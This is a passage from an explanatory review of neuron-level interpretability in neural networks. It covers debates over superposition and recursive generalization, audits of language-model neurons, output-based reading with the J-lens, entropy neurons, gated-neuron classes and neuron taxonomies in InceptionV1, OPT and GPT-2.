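If the finished neuron still fires for the "iy" in "Zelenskiy" as well as for "do it yourself", it is polysemantic by the usual definition. Cammarata's disagreement is about the cause. Under superposition, the two would share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere, whereas under recursive generalization, they share it because training extended an existing detector to something closely related, then extended it again.

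Gao illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli.

Whether this growth makes a network easier to read depends on how far it goes. If a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats, a strong connection to a neuron for US elections makes sense for both. But a single weight from the "iy" neuron would have to suit both Ukrainian names and home repairs, which is the same difficulty that superposition creates.

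Cammarata traces the idea to what he calls a forgotten subsection of a paper he worked on, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports that CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, has neurons that respond to a person or character in several forms. The first one found was a Spider-Man neuron, which fires for the comic-book hero, spiders and pictures of the word "spider". OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes CLIP's highest layers as organising images into "a loose semantic collection of ideas".

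Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for the paper by Goh and colleagues. He found that some neurons change abruptly between medium and strong activations, and that negative values, before ReLU removes them, are often interpretable. The second finding anticipates how he later studied 4e:55. He had not yet watched neurons develop during training, so although he could see that a neuron had a main subject and weaker related ones, he didn't know which came first.

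### InceptionV1 with a better design

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, which seemed to be a clear case of a network running out of neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the retrained network to be easily interpretable.

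If a shortage of neurons had forced InceptionV1 to combine unrelated things, an equally large network trained on the same images should have had the same problem. Cammarata blames the messy later layers on the original design, which he says made them overflow, and on weak visualization tools, which made them look worse than they were. When he retrained the original design, the later layers were messy again. He followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret and found that they were growing too far into neighbouring subjects.

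Another explanation for the improvement is that a better design may let a network use its neurons more efficiently, which would ease a shortage without adding neurons. Better tools also account for part of the change, since Gao reports that they made even the original InceptionV1 much easier to interpret. To separate the effects of design and tools, people could judge neurons from the old and new versions with the same tools, without knowing which version each neuron came from.

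### What happens with fewer neurons

Superposition and recursive generalization imply different things about small networks. Under superposition, if networks combine unrelated features when they run short of neurons, smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds.

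Gao describes a more extreme experiment in which Cammarata cut layer 3b, an early layer that contains curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connection bypasses this layer, so all input to later layers passed through those ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to various kinds of circle.

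This experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it first appears, because superposition depends on features being rare. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that were always present did not overlap. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so an early layer with too few neurons is a poor place to look for superposition. Shrinking a layer that detects rare things, such as particular breeds of dog, would be a better test.

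The 300-fold comparison covers whole networks, so it is closer to such a test, but accuracy matters here too. If a small network stays easy to interpret because it can no longer tell a sports car from a van, it has dropped some features, as the toy networks did. The result would be harder to reconcile with superposition if a small network could still distinguish a great many rare things without any of its neurons mixing unrelated ones.

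### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata gives the following estimates for Qwen3-32B, with each neuron's positive and negative poles counted separately.

| Role of the pole | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and for both dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each token.

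Earlier work gave very different results. Cammarata notes that his 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. But these figures come from different models and standards. The OpenAI project measured how well a short description predicted a neuron's activations, while the audit counted each neuron's jobs.

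The 90% figure counts poles, so it is not the share of neurons that respond to only one thing. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Each of these neurons would still have two jobs, which may be unrelated. The sign of the activation shows which job the neuron is doing, so the two are easy to separate.

Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis. He says the estimate varies with the layer's depth, the cutoff for weak activations, and what counts as one job. For example, if a pole fires for an English idiom and its French equivalent, one auditor might record one job and another might record two. The sets of neurons he examined more closely were small. At one point he removed the overall score, but early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number. He thinks the reason things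 share a neuron matters much more than the exact percentage.

Other researchers were more sceptical, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a top model works.

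Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because researchers can know what one neuron does without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Tigges and colleagues examined that question in the companion paper in November. The test of 23 models by inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs on each token, which does not show whether the things that activate a neuron are related.

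### Telling growth from superposition

Related things can share a neuron because of superposition as well as growth from a related core, so relatedness alone does not show which explanation is right. Many related things rarely occur together, which can make them good candidates for superposition. Few photographs show both a poodle and a spaniel, for example, so the two breeds could share a neuron with little interference. The table shows which explanation each kind of mixture favours.

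| | Often occur together | Rarely occur together |
|---|---|---|
| **Related** | Donald Trump and MAGA hats: growth | Poodles and spaniels: either |
| **Unrelated** | Office chairs and potted plants: neither | Tennis and volcanoes: superposition |

Mixtures that arise by chance from a network's starting weights could fall anywhere in the table. The most useful neurons for deciding between growth and superposition are those like the Trump neuron and those that combine things like tennis and volcanoes.

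Researchers would also need to know how often two things look related by chance. They could take neurons whose firings fall into two groups and ask people whether pairs of these groups are related, without telling them where the groups came from. In half the pairs, both groups would come from the same neuron. In the other half, they would come from two different neurons in the same layer. If recursive generalization is common, people should find many more relationships in the same-neuron pairs.

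Gupta and Kumar's index cannot be used to answer this question, because two groups can be distinct whether or not they are related. PRISM came closer by comparing a neuron's five descriptions with one another. The large differences it found in Llama would be evidence against recursive generalization, but the descriptions were too inaccurate for a firm conclusion.

A more direct test is to save copies of a network throughout training and record when each new trigger first activates a neuron. If the neuron grows from a core, the core should come first, and each addition should resemble something that already activated the neuron. If "do it yourself" had activated the "iy" neuron before "diy" did, Cammarata's account of that neuron would be wrong. If a mixture comes from the starting weights, the neuron should respond slightly to both things from the beginning. In superposition, a new trigger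 could be unrelated to the old ones.

Cammarata says the growth pattern holds everywhere he has looked. His most persuasive evidence comes from the original InceptionV1, because there he deliberately followed neurons that seemed hard to interpret. A random sample would show how common the pattern is, if researchers also counted the neurons that did not fit it.

### Calling things related after the fact

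Cammarata's account has a serious difficulty, which is that almost any two things have something in common. He explains the cat-and-car neuron by V shapes and the supposed dog neurons by symmetrical objects facing the camera. But cat faces and car fronts are also symmetrical and often face the camera, so that explanation would have seemed just as plausible for the cat-and-car neuron.

The two explanations can still be tested against each other. A V detector should respond to a jet of flame seen from the side but not to a round clock face, while a detector of symmetrical, front-facing objects should respond to the clock face but not to the flame.

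Chains of small steps make it even easier to find a connection. Suppose every concept has 20 close relatives and none of them overlap. Two steps lead to 400 concepts, three to 8,000 and four to 160,000, so four plausible steps could connect a flower to almost anything in a photograph. Rapeseed and broccoli happen to belong to the same genus. A researcher who looked at the neuron only after training could have used this to explain it without considering yellow things or dogs. A record of the neuron's training would show whether the steps happened, and in what order.

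The audit of Qwen3-32B needs a similar check, because an auditor who is good at finding themes might see one main job in an arbitrary mixture. Researchers could combine examples from two random poles and count how often the audit reports one main job for these artificial mixtures. If t is the true share of poles with one main job, f is the share of mixtures that pass by mistake, and the audit recognises every pole that really has one job, then

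reported share = t + (1 − t) × f

If the reported share is 90%, t is about 89% when the audit passes a tenth of the artificial mixtures, and 80% when it passes half of them. So even with a fairly lenient audit, the estimate would still be that most poles have one main job. It would fall close to zero only if the audit passed nearly all of the artificial mixtures.

### When human categories are at fault

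A neuron can also look mixed because the researcher lacks the right category. Some neurons in InceptionV1 fire when one side of their part of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. These high-low frequency detectors confused Olah and colleagues at first. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. Someone who listed only the objects in the neurons' top-activating examples might find a cat, a mug and a bicycle, and conclude that the neurons were polysemantic. The researchers had not expected such a feature, but once they had described it, they could test it with artificial images. Someone who knew little physics might similarly mistake the hypothetical direction that tracks entropy for a mixed one.

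Everyday language can mislead in the same way. English has one word for an uncle on either side of the family, while Latin has *patruus* for a father's brother and *avunculus* for a mother's brother. An English speaker would say that a neuron for uncles responds to one thing, but a Latin speaker might say it responds to two.

Neurons may also represent simpler ideas than the ones people look for, and a network may combine these to represent more specific things. For example, a model might represent the Golden Gate Bridge by combining neurons for suspension bridges, San Francisco and the colour orange. The San Francisco neuron would also fire for cable cars, so a researcher looking for a bridge neuron could mistake it for a polysemantic one.

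Cammarata's reading of the car circuit fits this view, because facing the camera is a simple property that cars and dogs share. Ablating the neurons could test this reading. If they detect front-facing objects, the network should get worse at telling front views from side views, for both cars and dogs. If they store a hidden car feature, it should get worse at recognising cars from every angle.

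## Reading a neuron by what it adds to the output

A neuron can only affect the residual stream by adding or subtracting its output vector, whatever makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards a topic or behaviour. A neuron adds its output vector as part of the model's normal computation, scaled by an amount that depends on the context.

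A researcher who studies only a neuron's inputs can miss what its firings have in common, as with the neuron that promotes "John" in texts about both password cracking and the Gospels. The inputs also may not show how the neuron changes the output. A neuron that fires only on "once" may raise or lower the score of "again", and the description "fires on 'once'" is accurate either way.

### Translating an output vector into tokens

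To predict the next token, a model compares the final residual stream with a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. Together, these vectors form the unembedding matrix, W_U. A researcher can make the same comparison with a neuron's output vector alone:

token scores = W_U × w_out

The neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens when its activation is positive and the lowest-scoring tokens when its activation is negative. Here is an invented example with a residual stream of only two numbers and the output vector (−2, 1).

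| Token | Token's vector | Score | Amount added at an activation of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | (0.9, −0.4) | −2.2 | +6.6 |
| Luke | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| banana | (−0.3, 0.8) | +1.4 | −4.2 |

If this neuron's strong activations are always negative, it promotes "John", though someone who looked only at the top of the list would think it promotes "banana".

The projection measures only a neuron's direct effect on the token scores, so it works best in the last few layers. An early neuron might mark that a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and later layers might use this to predict "Paris". Projecting the early neuron's output vector would not show "Paris", because the later layers raise that token's score.

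The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of the calculation. Researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the stream changes at the final layer. The average response over many positions and texts is a matrix, J, which they multiply by the unembedding. Applied to a neuron's output vector, this gives

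J-lens scores = W_U × J × w_out

Suppose the first number in a two-number stream stands for "the text mentions the Eiffel Tower" and the second for "the next word is Paris". A neuron with the output vector (1, 0) has no direct effect on "Paris". If later layers add an average of 0.8 to the second number for each unit of the first, then J turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.8), and "Paris" gets a score of 0.8.

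An average can hide differences between contexts. The score would also be 0.8 if later layers added 2 in 40% of texts and nothing in the rest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy responses that distort the average. Their improved version of the J-lens, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the poor clusters. They found it more reliable than the J-lens at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

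### Three objections to studying neurons

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to revisit three reasons researchers had moved away from studying neurons. Single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and facts seem to involve many neurons at once. In their study, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, they looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

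The "John" neuron, number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is an example of a neuron with unrelated inputs and a single output. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its positive activations are usually small and it works almost entirely by subtracting its output vector.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Three kinds of neuron show why "at once" matters.

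| Neuron | Adds two unrelated concepts at once? |
|---|---|
| Fires for password crackers and Gospels, and promotes "John" for both | No |
| Promotes place names at one pole and verbs at the other | No |
| Promotes both "tennis" and "volcano" whenever it fires | Yes |

The first two neurons are polysemantic by the usual definition, or would be if we did not separate their poles. The 1% figure is therefore compatible with most neurons in a model firing on unrelated inputs. It is also a share of cases, not neurons, so we can't compare it directly with Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Both figures depend on which concepts one counts as unrelated. Because Shone and Dunlap interpret output vectors with the J-lens, they could also miss a second contribution that the lens does not translate into recognisable tokens.

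The low figure is evidence about how these neurons developed, because training would put little pressure on a neuron to lose a harmless extra output. A neuron that always promoted both "tennis" and "volcano" would usually be wrong about at least one of them, but this kind of mistake can be almost harmless. If "volcano" has a probability of 0.01% in a text about tennis, adding 1 to its score raises that to only about 0.03%. The connection from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer model does little damage for the same reason.

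The objection about layers is that a vector may not mean the same thing throughout the model. What a neuron adds in layer 10 is still in the residual stream at layer 20, unless something has cancelled it. If layer 20 used a different code, its neurons would respond to the vector as if it meant something else. Moving a neuron's output to another layer tests this, because the vector's effect should change if the two layers use different codes. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and they describe neurons as writing in "an approximately fixed basis".

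This result can be consistent with evidence that representations change with depth. The stream may carry information about spelling in early layers and about the next word in later ones, while the direction for each concept stays the same. If so, researchers can directly compare the output vectors of neurons in distant layers. The exceptions still matter because a neuron whose output changes meaning between two layers could look monosemantic in one and not in the other.

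Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. To see how this can happen, suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of "John", and its nearest rival, "Luke", has a score of 6. Switching off four of the ten produces a tie, and the model gives the wrong answer only after a fifth is switched off. Their result fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that swapping a single neuron was never enough to change an answer.

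The neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. To name the author of the fourth Gospel, for example, a model might combine a neuron for the New Testament, which promotes "John", "Luke" and "Paul", with one for common English first names, which promotes "John", "Mary" and "David". Neither neuron stores the fact on its own, but both promote "John". Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. A useful check would be to count the neurons that fire on the same prompt and represent related concepts but make no difference to the answer. If there are many, it is less informative that the neurons that do affect the answer represent related concepts.

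### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have a role that you can't see from their inputs or from a list of the tokens they promote. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a group of neurons in the last layer called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is unsure. Entropy neurons make the model more or less confident while hardly affecting which token it favours.

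These neurons stand out because their output vectors are unusually long but have little effect on the differences between tokens' scores. The two properties seem to conflict because training with weight decay penalises large weights, so a long vector with no use should shrink. Stolfo and colleagues took this as a sign that the neurons affect the output indirectly.

The explanation involves the normalisation step between the last layer and the unembedding. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the numbers in the stream and divides the result by their standard deviation:

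normalised stream = (x − average of x) / standard deviation of x

The model then applies learned adjustments, which Stolfo and colleagues folded into the next matrix. When an entropy neuron fires strongly, the following happens:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. The vector points almost entirely in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, so it favours no particular token.
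3. The vector still makes the stream longer, which raises the standard deviation.
4. LayerNorm divides the whole stream by this larger number, so everything else in it shrinks.
5. The token scores move closer together but stay in the same order, and the model's probabilities become more even.

For example, suppose the stream has a length of 10 after LayerNorm subtracts its average. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, so the new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. LayerNorm then divides by twice as much, which halves the token scores.

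| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 87% | 2 | 67% |
| B | 2 | 12% | 1 | 24% |
| C | 0 | 2% | 0 | 9% |

Token A remains the favourite, but the model is much less sure of it.

The unembedding of GPT-2 Small nearly ignores roughly a dozen directions in the residual stream. This is surprising because the model has only 768 dimensions with which to determine the scores of 50,257 tokens. Stolfo and colleagues broke the unembedding matrix into 768 separate directions and measured how strongly each affects the scores. The strength dropped sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. All the entropy neurons they examined wrote almost exclusively to the directions past that point.

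To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the test while preventing the LayerNorm divisor from changing. The share of the effect that passes through this divisor is

1 − (change with the divisor fixed / change with the divisor free)

If the error changes by 0.05 in the normal test and by 0.01 with the divisor fixed, 80% of the effect depends on the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random ones, using 25,600 tokens. Fixing the divisor removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2's normalisation doesn't subtract the average, but it still divides by a number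 that grows with the length of the stream.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one such neuron. In one text, the model wrongly but confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron fired and reduced the model's confidence, which lowered the loss. When the model's prediction is correct, the neuron slightly increases the loss. Stolfo and colleagues compare this to hedging, which accepts many small losses to avoid a few large ones.

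The same neuron, 2378, is active when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 sequences of 100 tokens and repeated each one, so that GPT-2 could predict the second half by copying the first. Its predictions became more accurate and more confident in the second half. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. When they disabled three attention heads that detect repetition, the neuron's activation fell close to its first-half level.

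Repeated text can be about anything, so the neuron's top-activating examples could include names, legal notices and song lyrics. A researcher who sorted these by subject would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Projecting its output vector onto the vocabulary would not help, because every token would get nearly the same score. The J-lens also ends with the unembedding, so it should miss the neuron's main effect.

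Stolfo and colleagues found another type, token frequency neurons, which change the score of every token in the vocabulary according to how common it is. When a model has little other information, the overall frequency of tokens is a reasonable guide to what comes next. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions closer to these frequencies when its activation increases. It does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because the model predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. A list of the tokens this neuron promotes most might contain only unrelated rare words.

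These examples show that a neuron can have varied triggers and an unreadable list of tokens without combining unrelated features. But they come from small numbers of selected neurons, and Stolfo and colleagues report that the effects vary between models, so we can't infer how many puzzling neurons have a hidden role of this kind.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A gated neuron's weights also show how its output relates to its input. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the gate weights, up weights and output vector of each neuron in 12 models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

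When the gate is open, the neuron adds

SiLU(gate) × (w_up · x) × w_out

If the up weights and the output vector point the same way, the neuron strengthens what the stream already contains in that direction. Suppose both have length 1, the stream contains 2 units of the direction, and SiLU(gate) is 0.5. The neuron adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit, so the stream contains 3 units. If the up weights point the opposite way, the neuron subtracts 1 unit, which leaves 1. Gerstner and Schütze call strengthening "enrichment" and weakening "depletion".

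The gate weights determine whether this depends on something else in the stream. Gerstner and Schütze sorted neurons into six classes, using cosine similarities of 0.5 and −0.5 as the cutoffs.

| Class | Up weights and output vector | Gate weights and output vector | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | Strengthens a direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens a direction if a separate condition holds |
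| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Weakens a direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens a direction if a separate condition holds |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Changes a direction by an amount that depends on something else |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes in a direction that it does not read |

"Aligned" includes opposite directions. The sign of the cosine between the gate weights and the output vector carries no information by itself, because reversing both the up weights and the output vector flips that sign without changing what the neuron does.

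In the Llama model they tested, 25% of neurons were in the first five classes, and up to 50% were in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, conditional enrichment was the most common of the five in early-middle layers, while the last layers tended more towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information about a subject, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and that the later ones remove information that is no longer needed. They had not yet tested this by ablation.

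The method assigns every neuron to a class without running the model on any text, but the boundaries between classes are partly arbitrary. Most neurons in the orthogonal-output class do not have a cosine near zero. Many belong to the same clusters as the enrichment or depletion neurons but fall on the other side of the cutoff.

Cosines can also hide a similarity in meaning. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron's gate and up weights can therefore be at right angles and still both detect the same token. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes the neuron more selective, since both readings have to be positive to produce a strong positive activation. One neuron in OLMo-7B double-checks for "well" and promotes the same word. It fired most strongly on "Oh", where the next word was "well". A neuron in the orthogonal-output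 class promotes "there" after words such as "here or", using two different signs that the sentence needs a place.

A neuron's class does not always match its effect. The "again" neuron described earlier is a depletion neuron, and in its most common state it lowers the score of "again". But after words such as "once", it raises that score. The stream already slightly favours "again" there, which makes the gate reading negative. SiLU turns this reading into a small negative number, which flips the sign of the activation and reverses the neuron's usual effect. A researcher who treated SiLU as identical to ReLU would miss this, because ReLU would output zero.

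The same neuron also fired strongly on text with no obvious connection to "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it may be correcting interference. The stream holds more concepts than it has dimensions, so an unrelated concept may accidentally push it away from "again". If they are right, these inputs have only that interference in common, and no description of their subjects could explain why the neuron fires.

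Gerstner and Schütze describe their interpretations as possible explanations. They chose six neurons for their case studies because these neurons were likely to be clear. All six come from the last few layers and promote or suppress particular tokens. The classes also cannot show whether a neuron is monosemantic. An enrichment neuron strengthens the direction it reads, but that direction could represent Ireland alone or a mixture of Ireland and volcanoes.

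### How later layers read a consistent output

The "John" neuron counts as monosemantic only if we describe its trigger as "the next word should be John". If that description is right, the neuron should also fire when a text is about to name John Lennon, and should not fire when a text about password cracking calls for a different word. If it fires only for the password-cracking software and the Gospel, its triggers are a list of unrelated contexts, even though its output is consistent.

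Describing a neuron by the next word it promotes is easiest near the end of the model, where few layers remain to process its output. An earlier neuron's output reaches thousands of later neurons, each with its own weights for reading the stream. If that output represents "John", one later neuron might use it as evidence for a Gospel and another as evidence for the Beatles. The output would still have a single meaning, but its role in the computation would depend on what else is in the stream.

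A later neuron also can't read one output vector separately from the others. It takes a weighted sum of the whole stream, which includes every earlier contribution, and the counts by inneratom-ai suggest that large models have very many of these. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant neurons each shift this sum by 0.02, up or down at random. Together they typically shift it by about √10,000 × 0.02 = 2, which could be as much as a relevant neuron contributes.

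Interference in the crowded residual stream adds to the problem. If Linsefors is right that superposition is confined to the stream, much of the ambiguity would arise when later neurons read it, even if every neuron wrote a single clear concept. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson hold that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, depending on the context, which would place some of the ambiguity in the neurons too.

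The result from moving outputs between layers suggests that this ambiguity has limits, since a vector would be unlikely to keep its meaning across most layers if later neurons regularly responded to it as if it meant something else. But two sets of later neurons can still use a neuron's output differently while its overall effect stays the same. To detect this, researchers have to follow the neuron's individual firings and see which later neurons respond to each one. Tigges and colleagues do this, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as secondary.

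## Sorting neurons into types, layer by layer

Following a neuron's individual firings takes a lot of work, so researchers have often drawn up a short list of types instead and counted how many neurons in each layer belong to each type. Such a scheme is called a neuron taxonomy. Its sorting rule may use the inputs that activate a neuron, the neuron's weights or its effect on the output. Some published schemes classify every neuron and others leave more than 99% unclassified, and the difference often depends more on the rule than on the network.

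### Families in an image classifier

In 2020, Olah and colleagues sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. They looked at the photographs that activated each neuron, its feature visualization and its connections to neighbouring layers. They then grouped neurons that detected similar things, such as the same pattern at a different angle or in another colour.

| Layer | Some of the families |
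|---|---|
| 1 | Edges at a particular angle; contrasts between two colours |
| 2 | Edges whose exact position doesn't matter; colour contrasts |
| 3 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | Curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency detectors |
| 5 | Object boundaries, spirals, fur, small heads |

According to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item about the work, the first layer's two families cover 85% of its neurons, while the fifth layer has more than a dozen complex categories. Neurons that fit no family went into a group of "other units". Many neurons in the fifth layer were hard to place because they were too complicated to describe as shapes or textures but not yet specific to any object. Some seemed partly specialised for animal body parts but also responded to many other things.

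The researchers sorted the neurons by their own judgement. They suspected that some families were real, but called others categories of convenience or said they had little confidence in them. They had studied some neurons closely and others for only a few minutes, so a neuron could end up among the "other units" simply because nobody had studied it for long. Researchers who later trained sparse autoencoders on these layers found that some neurons they had been unable to interpret helped represent recognisable features. They also found curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed, so even a well-studied family can be incomplete.

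### Dead neurons, token detectors and positional neurons

Large language models have too many neurons to sort by hand, so researchers turned to automatic rules. The best-known schemes, from 2023 and 2024, are now dated because they describe older models with ungated neurons, though researchers still use many of the types.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron either outputs zero or fires, and the rules for sorting neurons needed only a record of whether each one fired.

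A dead neuron is one that never fired across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of each model and were more common in larger models. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent words and short phrases. These are limited in number, so a large model has more neurons than it needs in those layers, whereas later layers have far more ideas to represent.

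A neuron counts as a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time when any of one to five particular tokens appears, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its firings. Suppose forms of the word "title" appear 1,000 times in the text, and a neuron fires on 960 of them and 40 times on other words. Both figures are 96%, so it qualifies. If it fired 140 times on other words, forms of "title" would account for only 87% of its firings, and it would fail the second condition.

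The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most of them detected several forms of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". More than 80% had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens they detected. These neurons seem to help the model erase the current word as it predicts the next one.

A positional neuron's firing depends on how far into the text a token is. To find such neurons, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron fires:

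mutual information = average over positions of [f ln(f/F) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − F))]

Here f is how often the neuron fires at a given position and F is how often it fires overall. They called a neuron positional if the result was above 0.05. The table applies this rule to three invented neurons that each fire half the time overall.

| Fires in first half of text | Fires in second half | Mutual information | Positional? |
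|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | Yes |
| 70% | 30% | 0.08 | Yes |
| 60% | 40% | 0.02 | No |

The neuron in the middle row counts as positional, although position removes only about 12% of the uncertainty about whether it fires. The words in the text may explain much of the rest. Other positional neurons depend much more purely on position. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons fire only within certain ranges of positions. Together they cover the whole text, and none is redundant.

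The analysis of token detectors covered only the first half of each model, and the second half had no dead neurons. Positional neurons are therefore the only type the scheme identifies there.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, started from a different idea. If models trained from different random starts all develop the same neuron, it is more likely to have a clear role. They took five copies of GPT-2, ran each on 100 million tokens and compared every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others. Each neuron's score was

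excess correlation = average best match among real neurons − average best match among random mixtures of neurons

If a neuron's best matches in the other four models have an average correlation of 0.8, and its best matches among random mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while acknowledging that there was "no principled threshold". In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, were universal by this definition. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2%.

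They inspected many of these neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | A token's place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4–6 |
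| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Spread throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medicine or places in Canada | Not tied to one range |

Some unigram neurons respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters. Automatic tests for semantic neurons were much harder to write, and they said that this left many interpretable neurons uncategorised.

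They also sorted neurons by their effect on the scores of possible next tokens. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and leave most others alone. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a related set. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that don't. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, then gave way to suppression neurons in the last few layers. The pattern was very similar in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium.

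The suppression neurons for a set of tokens fired far more often when the next token belonged to that set, even though firing lowers the probability of those tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the errors of prediction and suppression neurons partly cancel when their effects are combined. When a year is likely but not certain to come next, a few neurons suppressing it keep the model from becoming overconfident.

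They took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour. However, the test is strict. Suppose each copy of GPT-2 has a tennis neuron, but the neuron in one copy also fires weakly for golf and the neuron in another fires weakly for badminton. Both neurons have a clear main subject, but their activations might not match closely enough for either to count as universal. The 98.7% of neurons that failed the test may therefore include many that a person could easily describe.

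### Stages of inference

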